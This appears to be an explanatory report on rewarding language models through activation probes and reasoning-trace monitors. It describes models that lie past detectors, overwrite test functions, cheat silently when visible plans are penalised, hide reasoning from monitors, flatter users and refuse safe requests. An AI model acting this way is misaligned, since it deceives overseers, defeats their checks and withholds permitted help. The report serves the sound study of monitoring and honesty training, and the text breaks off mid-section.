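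They then trained Llama on the labeller's choices in two ways. DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without the model generating any answers during training. GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares the scores of several answers the model generates to the same prompt. To score these answers, Cundy and Gleave trained a separate reward model to predict the labeller's preferences.

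The detector read only the original model's activations, and only during labelling. So, as with a frozen copy, a model in training couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could evade the detector only through what it wrote.

The table gives results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The detection rate is the share of the dataset's lies that the detector caught. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled which answers were lies and agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

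| Training method | Detection rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Llama lied in about 22% of its answers before this training, so the first model had become more honest and the second far less honest. With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as detectors got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. That limit is close to Llama's original 22%, so at the weaker detection rates DPO mostly avoided making the model less honest.

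### Why the break-even value was too low

These payoffs are the same as in the earlier break-even example, where honesty earned a higher average reward whenever the detection rate was above 1/3. At a detection rate of 57%, a lie is worth $2 \times 0.43 - 0.57 = 0.29$ on average, compared with 1 for the truth, but the model still lied 93% of the time.

The calculation fails because the 57% applies to the lies in the dataset, and GRPO taught the model to tell lies that the detector nearly always missed. A developer chooses a detector by its performance at the start of training, but the break-even value applies to the lies the model tells at the end. In this experiment, the initial detection rate had to be more than twice the break-even value.

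A better detector helped partly because it left the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Of some 60,000 lies in the labelled data, a detector with a 95% detection rate misses about 3,000, and one with a 57% rate misses about 26,000. The reward model needs these missed lies to learn which lies earn the higher reward. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact values of 2, 1 and −1 instead of the labeller's noisy choices, the detection rate had to be higher to produce an honest model. Something else probably contributed too, because lying rose from about 25% to 90% as the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of undetected lies that this reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%.

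This makes the good result at 95% less reassuring. An undetected lie still received twice as much reward as the truth, and the model was honest partly because the reward model hadn't learned to recognise undetected lies.

The KL penalty also mattered because it discouraged the model from moving away from its reference model, a version of Llama that rarely lied. At a detection rate of about 68%, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty made much less difference at a detection rate of 91%. Developers may not want to rely on this protection, since recent training runs often use a weak KL penalty or none.

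Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between GRPO and DPO to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question from the model and compares their rewards. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers, which makes it hard for the model to learn what separates a detected lie from an undetected one. Weakening the KL penalty had no significant effect on DPO, which fits this explanation.

They also tried treating every flagged answer as a lie, without reviewing it. If the detector caught 80% of lies and raised false alarms on 1% of truthful answers, this would avoid 48,600 careful checks. Results were similar to the earlier ones at detection rates up to about 90%. Above that, early results suggest that lying becomes more common again, possibly because the reward model learns about the detector from the many false alarms.

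### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward something a model can nearly always do, which is to admit that a claim may be wrong. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on questions that call for long factual answers in subjects such as law, biology and history. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A probe finds each checkable claim in the model's answer.
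2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high, the program asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. During reinforcement learning, the probes read a frozen copy of Gemma to produce the score from step 4. This score was the main part of the reward, and the program multiplied it by ratings of how readable and relevant the text was.

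On 999 held-out prompts, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The table below breaks down this reduction for every 100 false claims the original model made.

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the false claims they address | 13 |

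The trained model alone therefore accounts for about a sixth of the improvement. The rest depends on running the probes and inserting corrections whenever someone uses the model. The full method also generates 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose among them, but dropping this step reduced the benefit only slightly.

Much of the largest component of the reduction requires no training. Prasad and colleagues report in their summary of the work that inserting corrections into the original model's answers already gave a 24.9% reduction. Training still helped, since the original model reached a total reduction of only about 31% with both monitoring and inserted corrections.

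The 10% improvement in the model itself seems real. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests their quality was about the same, and scores on standard benchmarks changed little. But Gemini also decided which claims were false in the final test. If it consistently misjudged some kind of claim, the probes would have learned the mistake and the test would have counted it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

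Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

### Penalising cheating

*Steering RL Training* (2025) tested whether a penalty based on a probe could stop a model from cheating on programming problems. Qwen3-4B earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests, but it could also overwrite the function that ran them. Without intervention, it learned to do this in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and then cheated 79% of the time. The penalty stopped the cheating in every run, though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. It also worked better than a penalty based on whether the model had actually cheated, with 10% errors added. But a minority of runs showed signs that the model was learning to evade the probe.

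The follow-up by Wong and colleagues was less encouraging. They ran each version ten times, and most runs with a basic probe penalty ended in cheating. Unlike the probe that did suppress cheating, this one was trained on examples from outside the programming task, which may partly explain why the results differ.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these matched or beat real probes and text-reading judges that had been at least as accurate before training. Unlike a real monitor's mistakes, random ones follow no pattern that a model can learn.

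The rewards in this experiment show how a monitor's accuracy interacts with the difficulty of the problems. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 3. Let $m$ be the accuracy of a monitor that errs at random, and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests. The expected rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 3m \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 3s + 0.5 - 3(1-m).$$

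Honesty has the higher expected reward when

$$m > 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

For honesty to be rewarded more than cheating, the monitor must be more than 75% accurate if the model can solve half the problems, and more than 90% accurate if it can solve a fifth. If the model can't solve any, even a perfect monitor only makes the two equally rewarding. This fits the earlier finding that including easier problems made cheating less common. The easier set also delayed cheating by an average of 70 steps, and training for twice as long made little difference to the results.

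Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties and more sensitive monitors prevented more cheating but also made the activations drift further. When they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's reading, the model ended up giving almost entirely wrong answers in 40% of runs.

They then tried to improve the monitoring on two other tasks by using easier problems, more sensitive monitors, and either a stronger text-reading judge or a probe that removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. In the first task, a model answering medical questions could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A basic probe penalty had no effect, but the improved version lowered the rate of agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, while accuracy fell by about 1 point.

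The second task was to write short biographies, and the model could get more reward by inventing details. The improved probe lowered the rate of invention by only 9 points, while the improved text-reading judge lowered it by 86. The probe had detected 68% of the inventions in its training data, but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Activations are therefore not always the best basis for detecting misconduct, especially when it is visible in the text.

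### A forbidden file

The clearest success comes from Goodfire's study *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Goodfire trained Qwen3.5-9B on a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target, and the exact number is in a file the model is told not to open.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of games to opening it in every game within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's reading from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and eventually solved 96% to 98% of games without it. Replacing the probe with a random direction had no such effect. Training only on attempts that didn't open the file, without using a probe, worked in one of three runs.

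To test whether the change carried over, they gave the trained models chess puzzles in which another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened this file in 30% of puzzles, the model from ordinary reinforcement learning in 99%, and the models trained with a probe in at most 0.4%. The probe-trained models also solved between 48% and 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original model. They received no reward from a probe on the chess puzzles, so this is good evidence that their conduct had changed and not just the probe's reading.

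The game made honesty unusually easy, though. The target was always the lowest number in the stated range, so a model could learn to win every game without opening the file.

In Goodfire's second experiment, researchers trained two models to refuse harmful requests, with the main reward coming from a probe that read a frozen copy of each model. On a standard measure, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. But the selected models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and after longer training the models gave long moralising answers or repeated refusals. The reward penalised harmful content and gave no credit for usefulness.

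Two other projects applied similar methods to programming. In *hacktrace* (2026), 2% to 3% of the passing solutions in runs with a probe penalty involved cheating. That share is low, but it doesn't by itself show how much cheating the penalty prevented. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used an activation-based score to adjust $\Psi$, which sets how strongly each answer changes the weights. This substantially reduced cheating in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their programming performance recovered. The method did no noticeable harm where there was no way to cheat.

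### Choosing problems and grading answers

Probes can also provide rewards for work whose quality takes a lot of computation to measure. Wolf and colleagues trained a model to write practice problems for a second model. They counted a problem as useful if the second model solved it in one, two or three of eight attempts. A probe predicted whether a problem would be useful, so they didn't have to run the second model during training. When they tested the problems with real attempts, the share of useful programming puzzles had risen from 10.1% to 20.0% for a second model with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. For software bugs in projects that the training hadn't included, the useful share rose from 9.8% to 19.6%.

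Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to grade science answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. They trained a probe on the activations of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict whether GPT-4o would say that an answer met a criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with GPT-4o, the probe scored 0.835, while the model's written verdicts scored only 0.443. The model's activations therefore contained information that its verdicts did not reliably express.

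Using this probe as the reward raised another model's average rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took about eleven times as long to compute. In both projects, the probe read a model whose weights stayed fixed. Neither project gave a model a strong reason to deceive, so they are better evidence that probes can measure quality with little compute than that probes can make a model honest.

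### Does the probe still work after training?

A developer who trains with a probe may also want to use it to monitor the finished model. Goodfire's researchers tested their original probes before and after training. For the game, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. For harmful requests, they measured AUC, the ranking measure that Wehner and Fritz used. A useless probe scores 0.5 on either measure.

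| Task | How training used the reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | Differentiated through it | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Number game | Only as part of the reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Harmful requests | Differentiated through it | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Harmful requests | Only as the reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 |

Differentiating through the probe did much more damage than using its reading as a reward. The activations still contained the information, since newly trained probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the game and, after differentiation, 0.84 to 0.86 on harmful requests. But a developer who kept using the old probe would not have known it had failed. In a longer run on harmful requests, the old probe's AUC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

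Other results conflict on how safe it is to use a reading only as a reward. Prasad and colleagues found that their probes performed no worse on the trained model than on the frozen copy. Wong and colleagues, who used the reading only as a penalty, found the substantial drift described earlier. One possible reason is that Wong and colleagues' models were still cheating in most runs, while those of Prasad and colleagues and Goodfire had learned an acceptable alternative. The tests also differed. Goodfire tested its probes on text that the trained models hadn't written, so this test couldn't show whether the probes would catch new kinds of misconduct.

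In Wong and colleagues' runs, cheating became common before the activations drifted, so the probe failed first on the model's text. A frozen copy would not have prevented that failure.

Ordinary training can also make a probe less reliable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming, with no probe in the reward. They used a probe to read which of several items in the prompt belonged together. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was retrained at each stage, accuracy fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss.

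A probe can also keep ranking answers correctly after its threshold stops working. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Some models learned to say that it followed even when it didn't, because that answer earned a guaranteed payment. In ten such models, a probe trained beforehand still separated problems whose conclusions followed from those whose conclusions didn't, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the latter. The same threshold was still right at least 91% of the time in models that stayed honest, so it failed only in the dishonest models, which a developer would most want to catch.

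A developer can set a new pass mark with fresh labelled examples, or rely on a detector kept out of training. The second option is safer if that detector makes different mistakes from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues tested this with judges that read text. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never encountered fell by 30% to 34%. Kept-out probes might be more independent, but this experiment didn't test them.

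### When honesty is easy to find and pays enough

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments also help to explain why some models become honest and others don't. In their logic problems, the model could say "it follows" and collect a guaranteed payment $b$. If the conclusion didn't follow, it could instead say so and support the answer with a list that a program checked. This honest answer paid $r$ if the list was right, which happened with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. To a first approximation, honesty survives training if

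$$pr > b.$$

The model must be able to give the honest answer often enough, and that answer must earn enough reward when it succeeds. Across seven conditions, which also included programming and school mathematics, honesty did not collapse in any run that began above this threshold.

For example, let $b = 1$ and $r = 1.39$. When a model gave a valid list 66% of the time, its expected reward for honesty was 0.92, and it did not remain reliably honest in any of three runs. After extra training raised its success rate to 77%, its expected reward for honesty was 1.07, and it stayed mostly honest in all three.

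A model slightly below the threshold can still recover if it improves fast enough. In four runs that began at $pr = 0.95$ and $b = 1$, honesty fell and then returned, because practice raised the success rate from 77% to about 86%. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, keeping the initial average reward the same, the model had no incentive to improve and honesty collapsed every time.

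The rule helps explain the probe experiments. In Cundy and Gleave's dataset, honesty was easy because the facts were in the prompt, but an undetected lie earned twice the reward. On Wong and colleagues' hardest problems, an honest solution earned as much reward as cheating, but the model seldom found one. *From Rebound to Remedy* likewise found that cheating returned when legitimate rewards were scarce. In Goodfire's game and in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, honest behavior was easy to learn and well rewarded.

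Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs were correct and rewarded them for finding bugs. When the expected reward for a valid bug report was three times the guaranteed reward, both models came to call about half of all correct programs faulty. The researchers suggest using a large reward at first, while the model is learning to answer honestly, and reducing it once the model succeeds more often.

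A reward for individual answers also can't help much if no individual answer reveals the problem. Goodfire's researchers studied OLMo 3, an open model that became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure from users. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic, and adjusting their rewards with a probe worked no better than training the model less. Penalizing the model according to how much its preferences between answers depended on the direction for sycophancy worked better, and prevented the increase in sycophancy in OLMo models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

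Most of the models trained with rewards from a probe had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. The tasks were also simpler than most real work. The researchers knew how a model could cheat and could check whether it had, so they could train a probe and measure the outcome.

It isn't clear whether larger models would do better or worse. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in lying among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their detectors improved with model size, from an AUC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples, so a few thousand undetected lies might be enough to affect a large reward model even if a small one learned nothing from them.

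## What happens when the reward depends on the reasoning trace?

A developer who wants to reward a model for its activations needs a probe and labelled examples to train the probe on. A reasoning trace is already in ordinary language, so the developer can use a second language model's judgment of it as the reward. But the model in training writes the whole trace, so a reward can easily change its content.

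### A trace is both text and computation

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the trace and $o$ the final output, which may be an answer or an action. The model writes the trace first and the output afterwards, so the probability of the two together is

$$\pi_\theta(z, o \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(o \mid x, z).$$

The first factor represents the trace as text the model produces, like any other, and the second shows that the output depends on that trace.

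Standard models can do only a limited amount of computation for each word, so they cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. If a harmful plan takes that much reasoning, the trace will probably contain some sign of it, but monitoring traces will miss harm that takes little thought. The brief also says that traces don't perfectly reflect a model's computation, though in current models the two often correspond.

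The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy gradient update becomes

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\big].$$

A policy-gradient update changes the probability of the reasoning trace as well as that of the output, whatever the reward measures. If the reward comes from a probe that reads the model's activations, the gradient doesn't include the direct effect of changing those activations on the reward. But the trace is part of the sampled text, so the update acts directly on what the developer is measuring.

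### Steps, style and suspect thoughts

In process supervision, developers reward a trace for the correctness of its steps. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A grader could give a point for each correct line. A second trace with two mistakes that cancel out would reach the same answer but earn less. This reward teaches the model to reason better as long as its answer depends on the steps it writes, but the grader can't tell from the steps alone whether the answer depends on them.

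A developer might also reward traces for being polite, tidy or short. Short traces take less compute to produce, so even a developer who doesn't care what traces contain has a reason to penalize length. But *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that longer traces are typically more monitorable.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a length penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning traces. Another model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for how completely it covered the reasoning and how easily a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the combined score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These declines were modest, but nothing in the reward had encouraged the model to hide its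 reasoning.

In the most contentious kind of reward, a monitor reads the trace and subtracts a penalty if it finds suspect thoughts, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a coding agent for stating an intention to cheat sometimes removed the statement but not the cheating. The monitor can also penalise a model that considers cheating and decides against it, which is reasoning a developer would want to keep.

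### Two versions of a coding task

Whether such a penalty improves conduct depends on whether the model needs the penalised reasoning to get the best score. Suppose a model has to write a program that checks whether a year is a leap year. It earns 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and it loses 0.6 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace. The model can write an honest program that applies the calendar's rules, or cheat by writing one that stores the answers needed to pass the tests.

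In one version of the task, all the tests are correct and the model can write a correct program every time. In the other, a faulty test expects 1900 to be a leap year. It wasn't one, so every correct program fails it.

| What the model does | Reward when the tests are correct | Reward when one test is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest program | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, with the plan in the trace | 0.4 | 0.4 |
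| Cheats, with no plan in the trace | 1 | 1 |

If the tests are correct, the honest program already earns the highest possible reward. The penalty makes open cheating less attractive, and the model gains nothing by cheating silently instead.

With the faulty test, the honest program earns nothing, so the model does better by cheating openly even after the penalty. If the developer raises the penalty to 1.5, open cheating earns −0.5, which is worse than honesty, but silent cheating still earns 1. Training will therefore tend towards silent cheating if the model can manage it, and storing a few answers takes little thought. If the cheat needed pages of working, the model might be unable to do it silently, and a heavy penalty could then deter cheating.

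It would be better to correct the test, or to give a reward of 1 for reporting that the test is wrong. Honesty would then be rewarded as much as any kind of cheating, as it is in the first version. Whether this condition held also helped separate the successes from the failures in the experiments with probes.

### How pressure reaches a trace that nobody grades

Some researchers have proposed training only against monitors that see the final output, not the reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can still make models less candid in their traces.

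The first is generalisation. The same weights produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too.

The second follows from the update rule. Suppose a monitor gives a reward of 1 to outputs that look safe and 0 to the rest. The model writes a frank trace half the time and a bland one otherwise. Its output looks safe after 40% of frank traces and 80% of bland ones, so the average reward is 0.6. Subtracting this average gives frank traces an average $\Psi$ of −0.2 and bland ones +0.2. Training therefore makes bland traces more common, even though the monitor has no access to the traces.

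That may be what the developer wants if bland traces mean the model has no bad plan, but it is a problem if the model still has the plan and only writes less about it. Applying the monitor's verdict only to the output's words would stop the second effect but not the first, because the same weights still produce both the trace and the output. The paper introduces a remedy for each effect and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

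Experimental results differ on how common this damage is. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper from Anwar and Bakker's group, found that rewarding only correct results made traces less informative in two environments, one for mathematics and one for formal proofs. A monitor that read the traces became much less accurate, and adding a reward from the monitor reduced its accuracy further.

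*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports the opposite, that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make traces more monitorable even when that isn't a goal of the training. The gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer traces during training may have reduced them. The paper links the gains to the model settling on a narrower range of reasoning patterns. The two results suggest that the effect of an outcome reward depends on the task and the length of training.

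The KL penalty may also matter, because it usually covers the trace as well as the output and so rewards the model for reasoning in the style of the reference model. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs, one with a KL penalty and one without, in which models learned to cheat on programming problems. The traces matched the model's conduct only in the run without the penalty. Although there was only one run of each kind, the result gives developers a reason to count the KL penalty as a reward on the trace.

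### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI has also trained on traces deliberately. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The method has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts along with the relevant safety rules, and collects traces and answers that refer to the rules. A second model that knows the rules filters out the poor ones.
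3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the traces and answers. The model has to learn what the rules say and how to apply them.
4. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's use of its trace, with some of the reward coming from the model that knows the rules.

In one example, a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the request in its trace, recognised the trick, compared the request with OpenAI's policy and refused.

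OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. This is good evidence that training on traces can improve behavior. The third stage teaches the model a useful way to reach a decision, while penalizing suspect thoughts does not teach it how to reason instead.

The results provide less evidence about whether the traces are accurate. A model that has learned to cite rules might cite them even when something else determined its answer. OpenAI's tests scored the answers, so they would not detect this.

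### How far can models control their traces?

A model can hide its reasoning from a monitor only if it has some control over what its trace contains. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measures this control, which OpenAI calls controllability. The researchers took problems from standard tests and added one instruction about the trace to each, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. They gave 13 models more than 13,000 of these tasks.

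The current frontier models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often noted in the trace that they were failing but continued to fail. They had far more control over their final outputs. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions in 2.7% of traces and 61.9% of outputs.

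Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling a model that someone was monitoring it increased its control slightly. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. In one small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was not yet a major threat to monitoring, but warned that following harmless instructions is only a rough proxy for concealing a harmful plan.

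Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that newer models were much more often able to control traces of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of such changes. It tracks controllability and the ability to solve problems without a trace. The second matters because a monitor has less to read when a model can do more without a trace.

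Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without a reasoning trace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Developers have always tried to lower this number because it tracks general ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a trace. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this kind of reasoning.

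Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. The March study found that reinforcement learning lowered it, so the effect seems to vary between models and training methods. OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reaches a similar view from the institute's own tests of unreleased models, and reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

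If ordinary progress makes reasoning traces less useful to monitors, leaving them ungraded will not be enough to keep them useful. That strengthens the case for training that improves traces, provided it doesn't teach models to satisfy a monitor.

### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues use no monitor and reward traces that help to predict the output, whatever the output is. They note that the obvious approach, rewarding a model whenever a monitor judges it accurately, has brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

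Conditional mutual information measures how much the trace $Z$ reveals about the output $O$ to someone who already knows the prompt $X$:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x, z) - \log \pi(o \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is high when the output is likely given the trace. The second is high when the output was likely anyway. To estimate the difference, the training program samples $n$ traces and outputs for the same prompt, then computes how likely each output would have been after every one of the traces. The reward for the pair $(z_i, o_i)$ is

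$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $o_i$ after trace $z_k$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the output. The reward is high when the output is much likelier after its own trace than after an average one.

Suppose the program samples four traces, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.10$. If the output had a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be $\log 1 = 0$, because reading this particular trace would not help anyone predict the output. A model that always gives the same output to a prompt therefore gets no reward on that prompt, however clear its trace is, so the method works on prompts where the model could have given different outputs.

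The training also caps the reward at the 75th percentile of traces, so the model gains most by improving its least informative traces. A second rule limits how far the output after a given trace can differ from what the original model would have written after the same trace. Without this limit, the model could raise its reward by giving words meanings that a monitor would not understand.

The limit applies to the outputs that follow a trace, so the model can still write different traces. It can improve in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement, and the reward doesn't favour either. In revelation, the model does what it did before, but its trace now shows it. In replacement, the model reasons differently and so behaves differently.

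Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. For the model with shortened traces, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the training had not included, it recovered 24% and kept 73% of the reduction.

The second model had learned during training against a monitor to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its traces. The table shows its behavior before and after the new training. The detection rate is the share of cheating programs that a monitor caught by reading only the trace.

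| Training | Cheating programs | Correct programs | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Information reward alone | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |
| Information reward with the limit | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |

With the limit in place, the share of programs that cheated without detection fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated much less. Without the limit, the model cheated even less often, but about two-thirds of its programs failed the visible tests as well, so it had lost much of its ability to program.

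The third model, acting as a customer service agent, had learned to deny product defects and conceal its reasons just from reading invented documents about concealment and a monitor. Before the new training, it denied defects in 56% of relevant conversations, and a monitor detected 40% of the denials. Afterward, it denied them in 24%, and the monitor detected 93%. Undetected denials fell from roughly 34 in every 100 relevant conversations to 2. The model still denied defects far more often than it had before reading the documents, when the rate was below 1%.

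The method also helped models with no induced fault. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests and asked monitors to predict from partial traces whether its reply would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75% on HarmBench and by about five points on the other two sets. A probe that read activations also improved on all three sets, so rewarding the trace had made the model's other internals easier to read. Unsafe replies became less common on two sets and stayed about as common on the third.

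It is less certain that the training made models rely more on what they wrote. The researchers counted traces with at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by 10 percentage points or more. For a 20-billion-parameter model answering ethical questions with a hint in the prompt, the share of such traces rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap and the traces more than doubled in length.

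The reward has a clear advantage over a penalty from a monitor because it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. In a check on the science questions, training had not meaningfully increased controllability after the researchers adjusted for trace length. But researchers had deliberately created the faults in two of the three faulty models to make their traces deceptive. Nobody has yet shown that the gains would survive further training, or that the method works on faults that arise naturally in the strongest models.

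### What developers have promised and done

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other organisations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called readable traces a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety and asked developers to consider how each choice in building a model would affect its monitorability.

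In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's brief turned this into proposed norms. Under these norms, developers should publish tests of monitorability and use the results when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. They should prefer not to train traces to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need a written trace for long reasoning. The Forum declined to recommend that developers publish traces, because public scrutiny would create pressure to tidy them up.

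Both preferences apply only when all else is equal. The Forum names process supervision as an exception, since it may require training on the trace and future research might show that it is worth using even if it makes traces less monitorable. Deliberative alignment is also compatible with the brief, which discourages training traces for purposes other than improving outputs and actions.

OpenAI has made a more definite commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has also promised to report controllability when it releases a frontier model.

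In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by grading traces in some reinforcement learning runs. A new automated system had detected the mistake, which affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the rule. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise justify.

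Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' reasoning traces more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring traces, so protecting them had not been one of the company's main priorities. These incidents show that developers can't reliably keep a promise not to grade traces without good checks on their training code.

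### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The norm about architecture came under strain in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Such a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next word, so it can do more reasoning that never appears in the trace.

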